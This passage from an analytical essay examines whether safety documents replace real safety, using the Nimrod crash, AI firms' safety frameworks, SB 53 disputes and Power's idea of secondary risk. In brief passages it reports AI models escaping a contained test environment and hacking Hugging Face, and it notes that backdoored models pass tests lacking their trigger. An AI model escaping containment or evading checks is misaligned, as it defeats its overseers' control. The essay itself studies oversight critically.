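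Symbolic compliance is a related idea from Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment. Some of the offices did help employees, so symbolic compliance does not always involve decoupling. Her distinctive point is that courts let the regulated firms shape what the law meant. The equivalent in AI would be a judge who accepted a developer's safety framework as proof of reasonable care without asking whether it worked.

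### Tests that could not have failed

Safety researchers have described similar gaps in industries where mistakes can kill people. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for evacuating the area around a nuclear plant. The planners had little or no experience of such events, so they extrapolated from much smaller ones. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because they did more to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control than to guide anyone in an emergency.

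Drew Rae and David Provan, who study safety in organisations, distinguish "safety work" from "the safety of work". Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as filling in a risk assessment before climbing a ladder. The safety of work is whether the climber gets hurt. A company can do more safety work every year without making the work any safer, which is an example of means–ends decoupling.

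In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examine activities that give people confidence in a system's safety without justifying that confidence. They call this probative blindness and find it in both accident histories and everyday safety work. In the clearest case, the activity could not have revealed a problem even if one had existed.

How much a passed test should raise confidence in a system's safety depends on how often unsafe systems also pass it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is safe, and the system then passes a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time. If unsafe systems pass it only 10% of the time, the engineer should now be 96% confident, because 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) is about 0.96. If unsafe systems pass it 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 71%, so passing is almost no evidence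 of safety, yet both results appear in the risk file as "passed".

Some tests of AI models are closer to the second kind. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all, and that tests of inputs and outputs alone are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. A model with a backdoor will pass nearly every test that doesn't contain the trigger. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that no behavioural test can verify the safety claims that AI laws now call for. This weakness applies only to tests that a model passes. If a tester gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, that is excellent evidence of danger.

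### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later its crew had a fire warning, and soon afterwards the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Britain's Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out how the ministry had come to approve the Nimrod's safety case, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

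Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct low in the fuselage. The pipes there ran at about 400 degrees, and the compartment had no system for putting out a fire. The manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and no one had addressed it since.

The safety case was the best chance to find it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000 in total, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

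The analysts did list the duct's fire risk as Hazard H73. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened to that entry. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable".

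Haddon-Cave's main explanation was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this regarded the safety case as a form to complete. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss knew that it existed, so their experience was not used. The ministry was also trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer quoted by Aerossurance told the review that careers had once depended on keeping aircraft airworthy but by 2004 depended on managing the budget.

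The Nimrod case was mostly policy–practice decoupling, although it can look like means–ends decoupling because the ministry got its safety case and the crew still died. Most of the faults that Haddon-Cave found were failures to do the stated work. The project team broke its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read. BAE's silence at the handover was closer to deception. The approvals also illustrate probative blindness, because a reviewer who has not read a report cannot find the mistake in it. The hazard analysis itself was not blind in this sense, because it contained a row for the fatal hazard and a careful reader could have asked why that row was still open.

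Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. He was judging what would have happened, and investigators had to work without most of the wreckage. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Even if the fire began in some other way, H73 was a serious hazard that the companies and the ministry had left in place.

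*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described a culture of "paper safety" in which consultants produced long, obscure documents and auditors checked the process used to produce them. Years earlier, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints, including that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what happened in practice.

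Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that the armed forces write them in-house with help from air and ground crews, and that they be renamed "risk cases" so that nobody started by assuming safety. The government also created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts this among the review's most significant outcomes.

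### What AI companies promised and what they did

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including on testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assessed each company on evidence it had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

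Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The companies had promised to protect the weights but hadn't promised to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief copy them. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such models and so met the promise automatically. The scores therefore don't establish either kind of decoupling, but they do show that the White House obtained promises without arranging any way to check them, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main design flaw.

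The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve companies had published frameworks and six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Their failure to publish is policy–practice decoupling in its simplest form. In another example from the study, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

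Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving a firm commitment more credit than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. No company had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

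These scores need careful interpretation because the researchers chose a deliberately ambitious standard for a young industry and had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. Companies have also revised their frameworks since, including Anthropic in February 2026. Most importantly, the researchers rated what the frameworks contain, so the scores don't show how careful a company's staff are or whether it follows its framework. They write that raising the scores could make AI substantially safer "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but that assumption would be false under means–ends decoupling.

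The frameworks' content gives some reason to worry about that possibility. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. A developer could keep every promise in a typical framework while its model caused harms that the framework leaves out.

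Frameworks also resemble Clarke's fantasy documents in that both are plans for events nobody has yet experienced. But when Stelling and colleagues looked for safeguards against losing control of an AI system, they mostly found descriptions of open research problems, which earned the companies low marks. Clarke would probably have objected more to a confident plan, since these companies at least admitted that they had no solution.

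#### Alleged breaches of California's law

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

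OpenAI answered that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this model could not, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. Either OpenAI departed from its policy, as Calvin's reading implies, or it followed a badly written one.

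A later complaint is easier to assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to meet the law's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

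OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that its safety work was still based on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that the new document described how this work matched the regulations. OpenAI did publish evaluations of these models under the older policy, but the Midas Project says that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. The absence of published tiers is good evidence of policy–practice decoupling, though OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally. If the new document only described existing work for regulators, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, it also fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well.

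The missing category soon mattered in practice. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The same month, the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). The containment failure was policy–practice decoupling if staff had skipped the procedures, and means–ends decoupling if they had followed procedures that were too weak to hold the models. In the second case, a tier in a published report would not have prevented it.

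California sued OpenAI in November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, announced the lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), from Scripps News, reports that the accusations include deceptive safety claims. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. If the state proves that OpenAI knew its claims were false, "deception" will be the right word for its conduct, and the theory of decoupling will add little to the explanation.

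### AI safety cases

Some researchers want developers to go beyond frameworks, which describe what a company will do in general, and write a safety case for each advanced model. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the model is acceptably safe, so readers can challenge specific points in the argument. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted templates.

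*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this work with safety cases in older industries, where the practice formally began with British nuclear power in 1965. Engineers there start the case when they start the design, and revise it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin after the developer has built the model, and address whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the engines passed a final test. An AI developer who followed the older practice would ask before training whether the data or the training method could make a model deceptive.

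The AI safety cases therefore repeat a fault of the Nimrod safety case by examining a design only after its makers have settled it. A developer with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find its safety case convincing. The developer could also repeat the "safe anyway" assumption if it came to treat a series of uneventful releases as evidence that the next model was safe. That would be even weaker evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because each new model can do things that its predecessors could not.

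Other faults are less likely to recur. The developer's own researchers would presumably write the case, and would know the system far better than the consultants Haddon-Cave complained about. Feakins and colleagues also credit the AI work with rigorous testing methods, but criticise how it sometimes draws conclusions from tests. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is supported by evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Readers need that explanation to notice when a test could not have detected the danger.

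They also warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases more broadly and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides worry about a team that starts from the conclusion and then looks for support.

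One widely cited remedy is for reviewers to read a "risk case", which sets out why the system might be dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence eventually rejected the idea. This history is more a reason to change the name than to reject the proposal, which addresses a gap in the Nimrod review, where nobody had the job of insisting that H73 was still open.

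### The substitution claim, premise by premise

We can use Nimrod and the AI frameworks to set out the full argument that documents take the place of safety. The argument needs five premises.

- Outsiders cannot observe how safe a system is, so they judge its developer by documents.
- A developer can satisfy them with documents that do not make the system safer.
- Such documents cost less than reducing the danger, so a developer under commercial pressure will favour them.
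- The effort that goes into the documents is taken from safety work.
- Reassured by the documents, outsiders stop asking for more.

The premise about what outsiders can observe largely holds for AI, although anyone can test a public model and some failures, such as a hacked platform, become public. The Nimrod safety case shows that documents can satisfy their readers without reducing a danger. It is also plausible that documents are often the cheaper option, at least when they do not commit the company to anything expensive. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) criticized some AI safety practices for bearing little relation to the level of risk, as one would expect if companies chose practices partly for convenience.

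The weakest premise is that documents take effort away from safety work. A developer might have ten safety researchers when a new law creates enough paperwork for three. If the company hires nobody, seven researchers' worth of safety work remains. If it hires three people to write the reports, all ten researchers can continue their safety work. If the law also makes the company promise a test it had never run, the amount of safety work increases. Finding out which of these happens would require recording how safety staff spend their time before and after a law takes effect. The studies of commitments and frameworks did not measure this.

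The Nimrod case does not settle the question either. Haddon-Cave thought the ministry's safety cases were poor value for money, so the £400,000 might have done more good elsewhere. But the ministry was cutting costs across its aircraft support, and it might well have cut this spending too if it had not been required to produce a safety case. Haddon-Cave blamed the neglect of airworthiness on cuts and reorganisation, which would have happened even without the safety case.

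Critics can still make a reasonable case for displacement in AI. The people best able to judge a test for dangerous abilities often have to write it up too, and even a wealthy company cannot hire more of them in the few weeks before a launch. Displacement would therefore be most likely when a company is rushed and less likely over several years. Accident rates in other industries, examined in a later section, are a more direct test of whether documented risk management makes work safer overall.

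The substitution claim also works without this premise. A document that took an afternoon to write can be as harmful as one that took a year, if it persuades a reader to stop worrying. Haddon-Cave found that the handover meetings had "lulled" the project team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. In this version of the claim, documents replace the pressure for safety, however much staff time they take, so the claim depends on how readers react. In AI, many public readers have not been reassured. SaferAI gave most frameworks very low marks, the Midas Project complained repeatedly about OpenAI's, and California sued the company over its safety claims. Customers and legislators who read only a summary may be easier to reassure.

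### How written promises expose breaches

Defenders of these laws reply that a written promise gives outsiders something to check. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose the evidence behind their risk management, which lets public bodies verify what developers say. They value the law partly as a source of evidence for better laws later.

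The complaints against OpenAI support this reply. The Midas Project, a small outside group, could build its September case by comparing OpenAI's published framework with the reports on its models. Nobody could have complained that the tiers were missing before OpenAI wrote down its system of tiers in May. The Nimrod case also supports the reply. The open entry for H73 helped Haddon-Cave establish what BAE and the project team had failed to do, and without a list of hazards the fire might have looked like bad luck.

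But an outsider can detect a breach only if the promise is precise. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read one requirement, and a company that says it "may consider" a pause has not promised one. Companies can also change their frameworks, and *Silent Revision* (2026) finds that developers' own accounts of their revisions include few of the material changes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI systems, and better reporting of serious incidents.

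Written promises also make policy–practice decoupling much easier to detect than means–ends decoupling. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra, but to know whether that tier's safeguards would keep the model inside a test environment, someone has to try to break them or wait for a model to do so.

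## Secondary risk: protecting the organisation from blame

The more easily outsiders can use a company's documents against it, the more reason its staff have to write defensively. At the hiring company, the person who fills in the risk register may worry about older applicants losing out on jobs, and also about a lawyer reading the entry aloud in court. Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risks in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants. The harm to applicants is a primary risk, which the organisation is supposed to manage on behalf of others. The lawsuit is a secondary risk because it threatens the organisation or its staff with blame, liability or lost reputation. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments were devoting more and more of their effort to secondary risk.

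### From audit risk to reputation

Power began with auditors, who had used the term "audit risk" for the chance of approving accounts that contained a serious misstatement. Over time they widened the term to include losses that the auditor might suffer, such as a damaged reputation, and accounting firms took more care over which clients they accepted. This was sensible for each firm. But the law gives accountants a monopoly on auditing because the public needs someone to check company accounts, and Power feared that the profession was becoming preoccupied with its own safety.

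Over the same period, internal control, the routines an organisation uses to check itself, went from a back-office matter to a public one. The Turnbull report was written as guidance for British company directors but also influenced schools, hospitals and charities. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in response to Enron's collapse, required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on whether those controls worked. Power noticed that governments turned to the same kind of remedy after very different disasters. After the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients, for example, Britain debated systems for registering and monitoring doctors. Power accepted that societies have to organise against danger, but warned that such systems can give the impression of more control than anyone has.

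Fear of losing their reputation pushed organisations further in this direction. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. Shell had calculated that this option had the lowest primary risk, because it would do the least environmental harm, but it had not explained this to the public. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, and Shell lost money. Auditors normally ignore errors too small to matter, but even a small fine can do great damage if newspapers publicise it. Since almost anything might harm its reputation, a company that wants to protect it has to manage everything, which explains the lecture's title.

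*Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* argues that outside rankings of English universities create a new risk to their reputations, and that universities respond by changing how they work and becoming more defensive. AI developers are now ranked too, for example by SaferAI, and can raise their SaferAI scores just by rewriting their frameworks.

### Defensive reports and bland references

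British rules required accountants and lawyers to report suspected money laundering to the National Criminal Intelligence Service, and the press expected a wave of "defensive" reports. An accountant loses very little by reporting a harmless transaction but may be in serious trouble for not reporting a criminal one. Reporting even faint suspicions is therefore safest for the accountant, but it makes the serious ones harder for investigators to find.

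University references had a similar problem. Over the years, lecturers wrote blander references, each avoiding a small chance of a complaint. Together they made references less useful to everyone, including the strongest students, and employers who could no longer learn much from them hired consultants to investigate candidates instead.

Power called the lecturers' and accountants' behaviour "completely rational" and did not blame them for it. A lecturer who starts writing candid references takes on all of the risk and can't restore employers' trust alone. Power also doubted that weaker liability laws would help much, because defensive habits had become part of how organisations worked. The main harm was the loss of candid professional judgement. Experts gave their opinions in private or surrounded them with disclaimers, just when clients and patients most needed to know what they thought.

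The lecture contains little quantitative evidence. Power based the claim about accountants' growing interest in risk partly on an "impressionistic" look through 20 years of trade magazines, and the wave of money-laundering reports was still a prediction. The examples make it plausible that defensiveness can spread this way, but they don't show how much effort it diverts from managing primary risk.

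Anthropic has supplied a small piece of evidence on that point. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests of its models every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. The company is reporting among its own staff the displacement that critics suspect, but it would also have an interest in reporting this if it wanted a looser schedule.

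On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists ways it fell short of the old policy. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An outsider could have caught the delay from the dates alone, but few could have found the missing techniques, which mattered more to the primary risk. A company interested only in avoiding blame would probably not have disclosed the missing techniques, though Anthropic added that the lapses posed minimal risk.

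### Risk management before the financial crisis

Power returned to the subject after the 2008 crash. Banks had adopted enterprise risk management, which tries to cover all of an organisation's risks in one system. Its supporters expected it to stop departments from managing their risks in isolation, according to Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses Power's critique. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argued that enterprise risk management had instead followed "the logic of the audit trail", keeping within established boundaries and failing to confront how organisations depend on one another.

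A bank can record every investment and stay within every limit its board has set. But if other banks hold the same mortgage investments and they all try to sell at once, prices collapse. Each bank's records can be complete and accurate without showing this danger.

Power also criticised how banks understood "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take, and argued that boards should see it as the result of a continuing process that involves values as much as measurements. In Power's view, enterprise risk management gave at best security in some circumstances and at worst only the illusion of it, "the risk management of nothing". Power thought business continuity management, which plans how to keep an organisation running after a disruption, might offer a better model. The essay is an argument about ideas, so it cannot show that better risk systems would have prevented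 the crash.

The argument about dependence applies to AI. A developer can document its own model thoroughly and still miss a danger that comes from several developers racing each other. Developers have cited this problem as a reason to make their own promises conditional.

### Clauses about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

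OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework's section on that decision does not repeat the conditions that OpenAI publicly acknowledge an adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

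Anthropic has gone further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

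The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
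- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

These promises do not cover the case that worries critics most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

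In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

A reasonable primary-risk argument supports such clauses. If a rival's unprotected model already gives usable instructions for a weapon, a criminal can use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer adds a danger of its own, whatever the first one has done. A clause aimed only at primary risk would therefore treat misuse and loss of control differently.

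The clauses also manage secondary risk. If a company's framework lacks such a clause, weakening its safeguards breaks the framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The clause can make the same decision count as compliance. The best evidence of the clause's purpose would be how OpenAI first uses it. OpenAI could publish its proof of the rival's conduct and restore its safeguards once the rival improved, or it could rely on rumours and keep the lower standard.

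Anthropic has created some evidence of this kind in advance. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them and explain how that affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a trust that helps choose its members must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. A company concerned only with blame would have little reason to promise this. However, the yearly outside check on the policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is second-order control.

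Opinion on the rewrite is divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Power's theory can explain both reactions, because a promise that nobody expects to keep is defensive, but removing it also removes something outsiders could blame the company for.

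Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold in the appendix, judging by the models and rate of progress it expected. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic now has a duty to delay, since that also depends on its private assessment of its rivals.

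The announcement to investors also complicates Power's account. A prospectus is a highly defensive document because investors can sue over what a company leaves out, and in this case that pressure favoured disclosure. Whether secondary risk makes people more or less candid depends on whether they expect to be blamed for speaking up or for staying silent.

### What the revisions protect

Companies have also given reasons for their other revisions. These reasons are usually about primary risk, as one would expect from a safety policy, so they reveal little about motive. The table lists evidence that would reveal more.

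| Revision | Reason the company gave | Evidence that would help settle which risk it manages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: drops persuasion as a tracked category | It needs society-wide solutions and does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm | Whether persuasion tests can still delay a release |
| Anthropic, May 2025: excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The main threat is many users reaching an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees hardly affects | Internal threat assessments from before the company set its release date |
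| Anthropic, July 2026: gives fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Some details are highly sensitive and the company is growing | Who is among the 200, and whether those left out had been raising problems |
| OpenAI, August 2026: begins rewriting its framework and requires more monitoring | Models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds | Whether it keeps paying for the monitoring once publicity fades |

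Anthropic's change on insiders took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. The timing looks suspicious because a company that could not meet its standard in time would have had a strong reason to narrow it. But staff also study a standard most closely when preparing for a release, and find requirements that do not match the threat, so the date fits both explanations.

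OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for minimising them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, agreed that the new version was more sensibly organised and gave proper attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

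OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of dangers, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published for regulators in May (OpenAI, 2026), later covered it as harmful manipulation. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, and says it does so to keep its main policy focused on the risks it considers most important. This separation may protect a safety policy from cautious legal drafting, but it may also encourage a company to put its most demanding promises where a regulator is least able to enforce them.

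The August revision is the easiest to connect with spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to the intrusion into Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

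According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Its 2025 framework partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Still, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and it made such monitoring compulsory only after the break-in became public.

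### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job.

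The case is hard to classify because the same rule can serve both purposes. Restricting details of a model's weaknesses can reduce a primary risk by keeping them from attackers, but it can also protect the company from embarrassment or lawsuits. An observer could not rule out either account of OpenAI's motive without knowing what the researchers told METR, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated employees who mishandled equally sensitive information that made the company look good.

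The effect on colleagues depends less on motive. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who cannot tell which conversation led to their colleagues' dismissal may avoid all similar conversations. That would be the defensive behaviour Power described, and it could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A survey of safety staff, or a count of the concerns they raised before and after October, would be better evidence of this effect than either side's statement.

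### When fear of blame is useful

Power concedes that the distinction may be artificial for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation. An AI developer that sells to hospitals and banks needs their trust, so a serious accident would hurt the company as well as its victims. Protecting its reputation would then often require the same work as protecting the public.

An organisation's interests differ from the public's when the most harmful failures are not the most publicised. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may cause a week of headlines and almost no harm. Hiring software that quietly ranks older applicants lower may deny thousands of people an interview, and none of them will know why. A company that managed only its reputation would fix the chatbot first. Power adds that individual employees can have different interests even when the organisation's match the public's. A manager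 who might lose their job over a delayed launch faces a different secondary risk from the company.

Fear of blame can also motivate real protection. OpenAI's new monitoring uses a great deal of computing power, and it may catch the next escape even if embarrassment was the only motive. The Nimrod case also supports this objection. Officers presumably cared about their careers both before and after budgets became the priority, but in the earlier period, looking after the aircraft was a good way to protect a career. The effect depends on whether people expect blame for the harm itself or for an incomplete form. But blame for harm also gives people a reason to hide accidents.

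Motives are hard to observe, so an organisation's sacrifices tend to be better evidence of them than its explanations. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. A delay can set a company back in a race, which suggests some concern for the primary risk. But the essay also called for new laws, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the announcement could also benefit its reputation. Sacrifices that a company never publicises would be stronger evidence, though outsiders would rarely hear of them.

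David Rowe, a practising risk manager, gave Power a mostly sympathetic reply in *Is risk management dangerous?*, a sponsored article published in 2005. He dismissed many critics of risk management as managers who resented its limits, but took Power seriously. Rowe's own example was the "Y2K" problem, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would be enough. Companies spent far more, because being able to say they had spent £30 million was the best defence if something failed.

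Rowe concluded that much of the money was wasted, since places that had done little to prepare also had no major problems, but those places may have benefited from repairs by their software suppliers and trading partners. Rowe's account of why companies spent the money is more useful. Power's examples show people defending themselves with cheap, uninformative documents, and Rowe adds that companies also defended themselves by spending too much on the danger everyone was talking about. An AI developer could similarly put a large budget into the risk that dominates the news and neglect one that journalists don't know about, so high spending alone does not show that a company has its priorities right.

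### Room for honest mistakes

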